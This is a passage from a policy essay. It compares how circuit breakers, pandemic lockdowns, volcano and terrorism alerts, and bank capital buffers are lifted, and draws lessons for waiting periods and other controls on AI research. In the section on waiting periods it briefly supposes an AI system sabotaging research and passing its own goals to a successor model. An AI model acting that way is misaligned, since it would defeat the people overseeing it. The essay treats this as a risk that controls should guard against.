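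Two trigger levels set too close together can also cause repeated halts. In October 1997, American rules closed the market for 30 minutes when the Dow Jones had lost 350 points (4.5% of its value at the time), and for longer at 550 points. On October 27 the first halt came at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed at 3:06, the index kept falling, and at 3:30 it reached the second level, which at that hour closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that the short distance between the levels may have added to the selling, because traders who had just seen one halt could expect to be shut out by the next. SEC staff also pointed out that the index had fallen by at least 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945.

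China had the same experience in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both levels, and the market traded for only a few minutes between the end of the halt and the closure. On January 7 the index reached both levels again, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the scheme that evening.

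The American trading halts of March 2020 show how much the distance between trigger levels matters. After the four 7% halts, the index fell a further 1.0, 2.6, 5.2 and 2.8 percentage points. The American rule has six points between its first two levels, and the index never reached the second. If the gap had been two points, as in China, the same price movements would have closed the market early on three of the four days. The levels of a control on AI research need similar spacing. If a restriction lapses after a fixed time while the signal is still near the next trigger, normal movement may soon set off the stricter restriction.

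### The magnet effect

Traders know the price that triggers a halt. If they expect one, they may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes the price toward the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it would mean that some halts happen only because the circuit breaker exists.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing model a market with two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other about a share's future dividends. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because they can sell a little at a time as the price falls, but once it closes they cannot sell the shares they still hold.

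Suppose an optimist with $100 of her own has borrowed $50 and holds $150 of shares. She cannot sell during the closure, so if bad news arrives then, the shares could fall far enough to leave her unable to repay. Investors in the model will not accept any risk of that, so she has to sell at least $50 of shares before the market shuts. The pessimists must buy them, and will do so only at a price that matches their lower valuation. Everyone foresees this, so the price begins to drop before it reaches the trigger. It also becomes more volatile, and the chance of a closure rises as the trigger comes nearer. The effect is strongest when the pessimists own only a small share of the wealth, because they then have little influence on the price in normal trading but still set it at the moment of closure.

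The Chinese closures fit this account. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited some evidence from China that selling intensified as prices approached the 7% level, because investors wanted to finish their trades before the market shut. The subcommittee suggested raising the first American trigger from 7% to 10%.

The MWCB Working Group disagreed after the halts of 2020. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on March 11 without reaching the 7% trigger, and 12.18% on March 16 without reaching the 13% trigger. After the halts, the index settled at levels unrelated to either trigger. The one member who had also sat on the subcommittee changed their mind.

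This is thin evidence against the magnet effect. On three of the four days, the index fell 7% within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had almost no time to anticipate a halt. The index approached that level gradually only on March 18. The first two American levels also halt trading for only 15 minutes, whereas the model concerns a closure that leaves investors holding their shares until the next trading day. The 20% level does close the American market for the rest of the day, but the index has not reached it since the rule took effect in 2012, and the working group drew no conclusion about it. The model and the American data are therefore compatible, because investors have much more reason to rush to sell before a long closure than before a short halt with a known end.

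AI companies could react to an approaching restriction in the same way, by rushing through experiments while they can still use their newest model. Judging by the evidence from markets, they will hurry more if the restriction is long or has no stated end.

### Waiting periods for new models

The legislation that Amodei proposes would start a new waiting period for every significantly more capable model. Each wait would last 60 to 90 days unless an agency extended it. He described the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", referring to the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

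Anthropic has chosen to try a shorter period without waiting for a law. It will keep each model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for the first 14 days after training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen this period later. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

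A rule like this needs to define exactly when the clock starts and which models it covers. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a definition based on checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. The developer would file a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact contents, with an auditor. For the next ten days it could use that checkpoint only for safety testing, and lawmakers might raise the period in steps to 90 days. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named checkpoint early for one task, such as countering a model that was already causing damage.

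The hash stops a company from testing one model and deploying another. The scheme also compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so improvements too small to count as "significant" on their own eventually add up to a covered model. Training may continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but feared that developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and that improved methods would pile up in the meantime and produce a jump once training resumed.

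AI Futures Project would make the wait much longer, perhaps nine months from the end of training. In December 2026, a nine-month wait would limit companies to models that finished training by early March, before the AI share of Anthropic's research work rose from 1% to 26%. With a 14-day wait, researchers would almost always have the models responsible for the increase.

With a nine-month wait, the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, which gives society time to respond to what the model can do. An AI system capable of sabotaging research would also take longer to pass its own goals on to its successor. The rule has the most effect if AI research accelerates sharply, because nine months then covers more progress. People who doubt that this will happen therefore give up little by accepting the rule, as with IFP's if-then scheme. The group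 would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

### How much delay a waiting period buys

Researchers have estimated the effect of the shorter waits using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. Lifland estimated the effect on two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. He assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. His figures are medians from wide ranges. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

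| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research s times as fast as the one before, and the company has to wait w days before using it. In those w days, the old model does work that the new one would have done in w/s days, so each generation loses w × (1 − 1/s) days. If s is 2, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days per generation, or 42 days over six generations. If s is 1.5, the total is 28 days. For a 60-day wait, the totals are 180 and 120 days. Gould and Bostock's far more detailed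 model gives figures between these values for both waits.

The loss per model is probably even smaller at present. The Straits Times reported that in November the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Removing all AI assistance would therefore roughly halve the pace of improvement, but a waiting period withholds only the newest model.

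The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's offer tiny. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He assumes no progress during the waits and suspects that six generations is too many, so 84 days is an upper limit on his view. The calculation above, which lets research continue during the waits, gives at most 42 days.

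He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer period unless its competitors do the same. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Modelling the delay cannot settle this dispute, which is about how dangerous the technology is and who else would build it. The modelling is relevant to a narrower question, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

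Lifland is more favourable. He calls the 14 days non-negligible and sees value in practising the technique, though he wants a longer period. He also modelled Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining and found that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait has a much larger effect, despite being a third as long, because it applies to every new model, while the postponement happens once and leaves research running at full speed.

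### When a clock is enough

Everyone affected by a time limit can plan for its end. When the New York Stock Exchange halted trading on March 18, 2020, its notice gave the reopening time, 13:11:17. An AI company that knew when it could use a new model could schedule experiments and staff around that date, and would have less reason to lobby for release. It could not bring the date forward by making its readings look safer, as it could under a rule that depends on its own reports.

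A company would find it hard to manipulate the date on which a waiting period ends, but easier to fake compliance. An exchange enforces a halt by refusing to match orders on its own computers, whereas the computers subject to an AI waiting period belong to the company. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a simple delay on internal use requires outsiders to check how a company uses its computing power. Otherwise the company could run the forbidden research on machines that nobody monitors.

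A fixed time is enough when the work that makes release safe, such as gathering orders for an auction or running a standard set of tests on a new model, takes a known time. It works poorly for dangers that take an unknown time to find or fix. annawang expects more capable models to develop problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear only in long tasks or among large groups of AI agents, and so would lengthen the wait. The best time for a slowdown is also uncertain. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof therefore prefers controls that regulators can adjust as they learn more, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate, to a pause that may come too early.

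Lifting a control too early also does less harm if another control is ready. When trading resumed in March 2020 with prices still falling, the 13% and 20% thresholds for further halts remained in force. Limits on the computing power that companies devote to capabilities research could similarly back up a waiting period. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate such limits as about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The limits slow research immediately, while the waiting period has more effect later, when new models improve faster.

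A trading halt stops the prices that would show whether the market had recovered, so a stock exchange has a reason to end the halt without waiting for that signal. AI regulators lack that reason, because a model can be tested throughout its waiting period. Evaluators may know a great deal about the model by day 60, but under a pure time limit their findings would not affect when the wait ends. Amodei's provision lets an agency extend the wait in response to the results, but the results cannot shorten it. If the agency fails to act because its staff are overworked or cannot agree, the period expires and the company may use the model. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining has the same structure. The company will extend it if it is dissatisfied in January with its progress on safety, which it will judge itself.

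## Release after sustained evidence: how alert levels are lowered

Governments have often lowered alert levels for epidemics, volcanoes and terrorism after seeing evidence that the danger had fallen, rather than on a date fixed in advance. The precision of their rules varied widely. The rules for COVID-19 were the most exact, because hospitals and health agencies counted patients every day.

### On and off triggers for a lockdown

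In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, better known as Imperial College's Report 9, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated the spread of the virus through the households, schools and workplaces of Great Britain. In one simulated policy, social distancing and the closure of schools and universities would begin when the number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care in a week rose above an "on" trigger, and end when it fell below a lower "off" trigger. Even then, people with symptoms would still isolate and their households would still quarantine, so "off" meant milder restrictions.

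In the paper's illustration, the on trigger was 100 patients a week and the off trigger was 50, and the lockdown was in force about two thirds of the time. Ferguson and colleagues then varied the off trigger. The table shows simulated deaths over two years, assuming each infected person would infect 2.4 others without controls. With no measures, the model predicted 510,000 deaths.

| On trigger (patients a week) | Off trigger at 25% of on trigger | At 50% | At 75% |
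|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 13,000 | 15,000 | 16,000 |
| 200 | 24,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| 400 | 39,000 | 46,000 | 51,000 |

A lower off trigger reduced deaths and made each lockdown longer, but it did not change the share of time spent in lockdown or the peak demand for intensive-care beds. In the earlier example of weekly readings, however, a wider gap always kept the restriction on more of the time. The danger in that example was constant and only noise changed the readings, whereas a lockdown reduces the number of patients.

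Suppose the weekly count doubles every *a* weeks without a lockdown and halves every *b* weeks with one. If the off trigger is half the on trigger, each lockdown lasts *b* weeks and each break lasts *a* weeks. If the off trigger is a quarter of the on trigger, the count has to halve twice and then double twice, so both last twice as long. The lockdown takes up *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the time in both cases, but the second rule switches half as often. A share of two thirds means *b* is twice *a*, so the count fell half as fast as it rose. The calculation leaves out growing immunity and the delay before infected people reach hospital, but it explains why the wider gap did not increase the share of time spent in lockdown.

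A control on AI research is unlikely to offer such a favorable trade-off. Keeping the newest models out of research slows the growth of capabilities but does not reverse it, so a lower release threshold would mostly prolong the restriction.

The on trigger also mattered more than the off trigger. With the on trigger at 100, raising the off trigger from 25 to 75 added 3,000 deaths. Doubling the on trigger to 200, while keeping the off trigger at a quarter of the on trigger, added 11,000. Restrictions take two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers, so the count keeps climbing for a while after a lockdown begins.

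Ferguson and colleagues also simulated a lockdown with a fixed length of five months. Infections began to rise when it ended, and a new epidemic peaked later in the year. The better the lockdown had worked, the larger this later epidemic was, because fewer people had become immune. A low count at the end of the five months was therefore poor evidence that the lockdown could safely end, even though it was evidence that the lockdown had worked. They judged on and off triggers more robust than a fixed length when so much about the virus was uncertain.

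### Austin's staged alerts

Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) proposed a lockdown rule for Austin, Texas, in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, after the mayor and the county judge asked for one the city could apply. The rule used one measurement for the trigger and two for release. A lockdown would begin when the seven-day average of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions rose above a threshold. It would end when the average was back below that threshold and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60% of the 3,240 beds available for them. The bed condition was meant to prevent a premature release. Beds empty more slowly than admissions fall, so this condition delays release even though the admissions threshold is the same in both directions.

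Duque and colleagues calculated the threshold that would minimise days of lockdown while keeping hospitals within capacity. The best threshold was 80 admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and 215 after that, with an average of 135 days of lockdown by September 2021. A round figure of 50 a day would have added more than 150 days. But these results depended on the assumption that measures to shield vulnerable people would cut transmission to them by 95%. If the cut was only 80%, the best thresholds fell to 30 and 110, and the lockdown grew to 346 days.

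Austin adopted a four-stage alert system in May 2020. In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) described how they set its thresholds. They assumed that a day in each stage cost society ten times as much as a day in the stage below, and looked for the lowest-cost rule with at least a 95% chance of keeping intensive care within capacity. From October 2020 the best thresholds were 10 admissions a day for the yellow stage, 20 for orange and 120 for red. The rule used the same thresholds to lower the alert level. To prevent rapid switching between stages, it used the seven-day average of admissions and required at least two weeks in each stage.

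Yang and colleagues ran 300 simulations of this rule and of several alternatives. One alternative had only the yellow and red stages. Another used France's thresholds, based on the share of intensive-care beds occupied by COVID-19 patients, and a third used the Harvard Global Health Institute's reopening criteria, based on new cases.

| Rule | Median days in the red stage | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
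|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimised, two stages | 65 | 1.7% |
| French thresholds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard criteria | 42 | 0% |

The two-stage result is a good argument for graduated controls. Without the orange stage, the city would spend more than four times as long under the strictest rules for roughly the same protection. The French thresholds did badly on both measures, probably because beds fill some time after admissions begin to rise. The comparison somewhat favours the optimised rules, because Yang and colleagues tested every rule on the model they had used for the optimisation.

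In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID-19 patients, one of the inputs used to set the thresholds, from 331 beds to 200, because they were short of staff and had more patients with other illnesses. The researchers concluded that the orange and red stages should start at lower thresholds. City officials waited to announce the change until hospitalisations began to rise, because they feared that an early revision would damage public trust.

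Austin entered the red stage on December 23, and the number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on January 12. The city moved down to orange on February 9 and to yellow on March 13. The red stage lasted 48 days and ended four weeks after the peak. The two-week minimum had long passed, so the number of admissions determined the date. By late March, the county that includes Austin had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 across Texas. Yang and colleagues partly attribute this difference to the alert system, but places in Texas differ in many other ways that affect death rates.

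The model's two-week minimum applied in both directions, so a city that had just entered the orange stage could not move to red for two weeks, however fast admissions rose. That rule would suit AI controls badly, because when a danger can grow quickly, a minimum hold should delay only the loosening of controls.

### Germany's emergency brake and Italy's tiers

*The research on the dynamics of the Corona pandemic in Germany* notes that for some months Germany used the same limit for tightening and loosening restrictions, 50 new infections per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days. The federal emergency brake (*Bundesnotbremse*) of April 2021 still used a single threshold, but cases had to stay below it for longer to lift restrictions than they had to stay above it to impose them. Restrictions began in a district after three consecutive days above 100 weekly cases per 100,000 and ended after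 five consecutive working days below 100.

Five days below the threshold is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each daily figure covers the previous seven days. Two successive figures share six days of reports, and five in a row may draw on only 11 days. A single week with few reports, for example because fewer people took tests, could account for most of the run.

Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´*, compared how fast cases changed in Germany's 16 states before Easter, around Easter and after the federal emergency brake took effect on April 24. On average, cases were rising in every age group before the brake and falling afterwards. The fall was significant among people aged 15 to 59, few of whom had been vaccinated. In Hamburg, which had imposed a curfew and strict limits on contacts three weeks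 earlier, the brake made no detectable difference.

The Hamburg result suggests that the restrictions helped bring cases down. The evidence is limited because growth had already slowed around Easter and the brake applied to the whole country, which left no comparison group. The study is also about the start of the restrictions, so it doesn't show whether five working days was the right wait before ending them.

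Italy required a longer period of good evidence. From November 6, 2020, the government placed each region in a yellow, orange or red tier, from mildest to strictest. According to *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions*, the tier depended on a risk assessment that included weekly cases, the share of intensive-care beds in use and the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects). A region had to stay at a lower level of risk for 14 days before its restrictions eased, and it then moved down only one tier.

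Tightening could be much faster. Lombardy, the region around Milan, spent only four days in the orange tier before moving to a specially created "strengthened orange" on March 5, 2021, according to *The impact of school closure intervention during the third wave*. The change closed all schools.

It is hard to tell how much the tiers achieved. In *Impact of tiered restrictions on human activities*, new cases peaked at 58 a day per 100,000 people on November 13, a week after the tiers began. But Italy had been tightening national restrictions since October 14, and many of the people who tested positive in that week must have caught the virus before November 6. Daily deaths fell from about 1.2 per 100,000 at the beginning of December to 0.8, then stayed there through January, possibly because regions loosened their restrictions as their figures improved. People also showed signs of pandemic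 fatigue under the stricter tiers, so the last days of a long wait under the 14-day condition may have protected them less than the first.

### Volcanoes, where experts decide

Volcano observatories seldom have a single number to compare with a threshold. Most of their alert scales describe the typical signs of each level, such as earthquakes, swelling of the ground and changes in gas, and scientists judge which description fits. Judging when to lower the level is difficult because a drop in earthquakes could mark the end of the episode or only a pause. At a volcano whose vent has closed, magma may rise and stall several times before it breaks through.

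*An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compared alert levels with the dates of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013.

| What the observatory did | Eruptions |
|---|---|
| Never raised the level | 75 |
| Raised it only after the eruption had begun | 76 |
| Raised it beforehand, but not high enough | 28 |
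| Raised it beforehand to an appropriately high level | 10 |
| Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 |

Winson and colleagues also found that 33% of all alerts, or about 59, ended without an eruption in the following 30 days. In five other cases, observatories lowered an alert before any eruption and one followed within 30 days. Observatories therefore lowered an alert before any eruption about 64 times, with a failure rate of roughly one in 13. Extending the period to 60 days did not change the study's results.

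Observatories could achieve the same low rate by keeping every alert in force for far too long, which the study's categories do not measure, so the rate does not prove that they lower alerts at the right time. Because late and missing alerts far outnumber premature ones, Winson and colleagues advise observatories to raise the level more freely, even when an eruption is quite uncertain. An observatory that takes this advice will have more alerts to lower, and so more chances to lower one too soon.

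Better instruments seem to help. Observatories raised the alert level before 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and before 43% at those with three or four along with other equipment. But a person still has to make the decision, and Winson and colleagues suspect that aversion to risk and concern for reputation have a large effect on it, although they could not measure that effect. A scientist who lowers an alert a week before a deadly eruption will be blamed by name, and is unlikely to be blamed in the same way for keeping an alert in place a week too long.

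When the volcano La Soufrière, on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, showed signs of unrest in 1976, the authorities evacuated 73,000 people and, relying on judgement, kept them away for nine months. The feared eruption never came, and some people later considered the evacuation unnecessary. Hincks and colleagues argued in 2014, from a probabilistic analysis of the scientific evidence, that evacuating had been appropriate under such uncertainty. However, a sound decision to impose a restriction does not justify every later month of it, and the authorities needed to judge afresh when the evacuees could go home.

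### The American terrorism scale

In March 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the United States introduced a five-level colour scale for the risk of terrorist attack: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The national level began at yellow and never fell below it. A Department of Homeland Security chronology gives the date of each change and the official reasons. The aviation alert in the last row was still in force on November 2, 2010, according to the department's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010).

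| Start of orange alert | Scope | Days | Main reasons for lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2002 | National | 14 | Review of intelligence, anniversary of September 11 over |
| February 7, 2003 | National | 20 | Review of intelligence, hajj period over |
| March 17, 2003 | National | 30 | Review of intelligence |
| May 20, 2003 | National | 10 | Fewer warnings, holiday weekend over |
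| December 21, 2003 | National | 19 | Reduced threat, holidays over |
| August 1, 2004 | Financial firms in three areas | 101 | New permanent protection in place |
| July 7, 2005 | Mass transit | 36 | New long-term security measures |
| August 10, 2006 | Aviation | Over 1,500 | Not lowered by November 2010 |

All five national orange alerts ended within 30 days, so the scale only partly deserves its reputation for going up and never coming down. Four of them ended after the date around which officials feared an attack had passed. The department ended the alerts for financial firms and mass transit because those targets were now better protected, so it didn't need to show that terrorists had lost interest in them. IFP's suggestion that greater resilience could raise the threshold for pacing AI follows the same logic.

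The yellow level had neither an end date nor a stated condition for release. In a 2007 article, Shapiro and Cohen noted that the presidential directive behind the scale did not define a "high" or "severe" risk. An earlier federal plan, from January 2001, had described in detail what kind of intelligence would trigger each level. Without such a description, officials could not cite a condition that justified moving from yellow to blue, and anyone who lowered the level would have had to defend the decision after the next attack.

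The vagueness also reduced public trust in the system. Shapiro and Cohen cite an August 2004 survey in which 38% of likely voters thought the government might be using the alerts for political reasons. They add that no raised alert had ended because the authorities broke up a terrorist cell, although the White House mentioned disrupted operations among its reasons for lowering the level in September 2002. The public had little means of checking whether an alert had been right.

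In July 2009 Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, appointed a task force to review the scale. In its executive summary, which Security Debrief reproduced, the task force found that the level went up more easily than it came down and said that "the escalators need to run both ways." It recognised that lowering the level was difficult for the department as an institution, so it proposed a "forcing mechanism" that would lower the level automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence gave a reason to keep it up.

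The task force members also wanted to cut the five alert levels to three, with "guarded" as the lowest, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). This would give officials a lowest level that they could realistically return to after an alert.

The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), the minutes of the meeting that approved the report, records a debate about whether the level should come down automatically or when certain triggers were met. Council member Harold Schaitberger complained that New York and Washington seemed to have been at orange permanently, which made the alert less meaningful, and asked how quickly the default would work. William Webster, the council's chair, answered that the burden would be on those who wanted to keep the alert.

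If the 15-day default had applied to the earlier alerts, officials would have had to justify three of the five national ones a second time. They would have had to justify the aviation alert again about 100 times by November 2010, if each renewal lasted 15 days. They might have had good grounds for keeping it in August 2006, when British police had just uncovered a plot against airliners, but they would have found it harder to produce fresh intelligence every two weeks for four years.

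### Alerts with an expiry date

The department announced in January 2011 that it would replace the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Security Magazine reported that the new system was based on the task force's findings. Each alert describes a specific threat and expires automatically on a set date. The Secretary can extend, change or cancel it before then, according to Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*.

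Automatic expiry solved the problem of alerts that never came down, but Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, found that the new system had not issued any alerts since it began. The expiry date is probably not the main reason, because the new alerts also required much more specific information about a threat than the old ones had. Because there were no alerts, the system's first four years provide no evidence on how well automatic expiry works.

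In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security added a less urgent kind of notice, the bulletin, for general threats. Bulletins expire too, but a new one can follow. The department issued one on May 15, 2017, and another on November 9. The second was to run until May 9, 2018, and described a "generational fight" against terrorism. A threat expected to last a generation will not end in six months, so renewal becomes routine. Because bulletins expire, officials must still publish a current description of the threat twice a year, which the yellow level never required.

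### Small steps and a default

The pandemic rules of Germany and Italy tightened faster than they loosened, which suits a danger that can double within days. Having an alert scale does not guarantee that the level will be raised quickly. In three quarters of the eruptions in the volcano record, the observatory raised the level too late or not at all.

Moving down one level at a time makes each release a test. When Austin went from red to orange, officials could see whether admissions rose again while several restrictions remained in force. An AI company on the illustrative ladder could likewise move from limits on research use to outside testing. The company would resume using its newest models in research, and evaluators would still have access to them. The evaluators could then see how much faster the work went, which readings taken under the stricter limits could not show.

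The test works only if the company stays at each level longer than the signal takes to respond. Hospital numbers took two to three weeks to reflect a change in restrictions, so Italy's 14 days were barely enough for the indicators based on intensive care. A regulator would learn almost nothing about a three-month AI training run from two good weeks after a release, so it would need to wait at least one full run before taking the next step down.

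The rule must also cover cases where officials make no decision. Germany's restrictions ended automatically once the figures met the condition, whereas the colour scale stayed at the same level until somebody changed it. The task force's default of release suited terrorism because the government held the evidence and could produce any intelligence that justified an alert.

In AI research, the company under restriction has most of the evidence, including its logs, test results and models. If the restriction lapsed unless a regulator proved that the danger continued, the company would gain by disclosing as little as possible. If the restriction continued until the company showed that the danger had fallen, the company would have a reason to produce evidence, but also to select the most flattering evidence. A restriction that continues by default needs a deadline for the regulator to respond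 with published reasons. Otherwise a company could meet every condition and still wait for years, as the airlines did under their orange alert.

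## Release by official judgement: the countercyclical capital buffer

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks must hold while lending is booming and may use when they make losses. Bank regulators publish a formula for the buffer, but officials decide when to lift the requirement and may overrule the formula. Germany's pandemic restrictions, by contrast, ended automatically once case numbers met a published condition.

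### What the buffer is for

A bank's capital is the funding it does not owe to anyone, mainly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Losses on loans reduce capital first, so depositors are safe until the capital runs out. Regulators set how much capital a bank must have as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones.

Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and £9.5 billion of capital. It must hold capital equal to 9.5% of those assets, of which the countercyclical buffer makes up 2.5 percentage points. The bank then loses £2 billion in a recession. To get back to 9.5% without raising new capital, it has to shrink its risk-weighted assets to about £79 billion, largely by refusing loans. If many banks do this at once, sound businesses fail for lack of credit, and the banks lose more. If regulators remove the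 buffer, the requirement falls to 7%, and the bank can keep lending as before with £0.5 billion to spare.

The Basel Committee, which sets standards that national bank regulators apply, introduced the buffer after the financial crisis of 2007–09. According to its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the buffer's main aim is to keep credit flowing when the financial system comes under stress after a boom. A higher requirement may also restrain the boom by making loans more expensive, but the committee regards that as a side benefit.

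### The credit-to-GDP gap

The formula starts with the total debt of households and non-financial companies as a percentage of GDP. Debt tends to grow faster than GDP as a financial system develops, so the formula compares this ratio with its own long-term trend. The credit-to-GDP gap is the ratio minus the trend, in percentage points. If the gap is 2 or less, the buffer is zero, and if it is 10 or more, the buffer is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. In between, the buffer rises in a straight line:

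buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

In the first quarter of 2006, British private debt was 134.3% of GDP and the trend was 128.1%. The gap was 6.2 points, which gives a buffer of 2.5% × 4.2/8, or 1.3%. The buffer did not yet exist. The Basel Committee published the British figures to illustrate the formula, and the last column below shows the results of applying the formula to them.

| Quarter | Debt (% of GDP) | Trend | Gap | Buffer under the formula |
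|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, second | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006, third | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2006, fourth | 140.9 | 131.9 | 9.0 | 2.2% |
| 2007, first | 143.6 | 133.3 | 10.3 | 2.5% |
| 2007, third | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The committee set the lower threshold low enough for the buffer to start two or three years before a crisis, because banks need about a year to raise capital, and high enough for it to stay at zero in normal times. It set the upper threshold so that the buffer would reach its maximum before a major crisis. In Britain the gap passed 2 points exactly three years before the banking crisis began in the third quarter of 2007.

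The formula has no separate release threshold, but its sliding scale turns noise in the signal into small adjustments. Between the third quarter of 2006 and the first quarter of 2007, the gap dipped from 10 to 9 and rose again to 10.3. A control that was fully on at 10 and fully off below it would have switched off and on again, whereas the buffer would only have moved from 2.5% to 2.2% and back. A sliding scale suits a requirement that regulators can set at any percentage, but it is harder to apply to a rule such as keeping the newest AI models out of research.

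The formula can also miss a crisis. In the year before German banks got into trouble in 2007, Germany's ratio averaged 11 points below its trend, so the formula would have required no buffer. German banks suffered mainly from their exposure to other countries, which the ratio missed because it measured domestic debt.

### Why officials decide the release

If British regulators had waited for the gap to close, the formula would have kept the buffer at its maximum when banks most needed to use it. By early 2009, a year and a half into the crisis, the gap had grown to 23.8 points. Debt was still rising and GDP was falling, and both increased the ratio.

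The Basel Committee looked for a better release signal but found none that worked reliably. House and share prices drop back towards their trend long before banks come under strain, so relying on them would have released the buffer too early. In Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, GDP kept growing for more than a year after the crisis began. Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay because they might default, jumped at the right time in 2007. But they also jumped after the dot-com boom, when no banking crisis followed, and long-term American spreads narrowed during the banking crisis of the late 1980s.

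The committee therefore let national authorities use their judgement both to impose the buffer and to lift it. They must calculate and publish the credit-to-GDP gap, but may give more weight to other evidence if they explain what they used and how. This arrangement is called guided discretion. Outsiders can judge the decision against the published gap, even when officials depart from it.

Officials can release the buffer gradually if credit growth slows and risks fade without a crisis. If losses or market stress occur, they should cut it promptly and say how long they expect the cut to last, so that banks do not hold on to the freed capital in case the buffer soon rises again.

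Regulators normally announce increases in the buffer up to 12 months ahead, while cuts take effect at once. A year's notice lets a bank meet a higher requirement by keeping more of its profits, when a week's notice might force it to stop lending. A bank that is already losing money gains nothing from waiting for a cut. The notice period also limits flapping, because regulators who have cut the buffer usually need many months to restore it. This delay is in effect a minimum hold on the released state, unlike the minimum holds discussed earlier, which keep a restriction in force.

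### The releases of March 2020

On March 11, 2020, two days after the first American trading halt of that month, the Bank of England (2020) cut the British buffer from 1% to zero. The rate had been due to reach 2% by December. The Bank expected to keep it at zero for at least 12 months, and the notice period for increases meant that none would take effect before March 2022. It estimated that the freed capital could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, 13 times banks' net lending to them in 2019, but this was not a forecast of how much banks would lend. The Bank also told banks not to increase dividends or bonuses in response, since capital paid out to shareholders and staff can't support loans.

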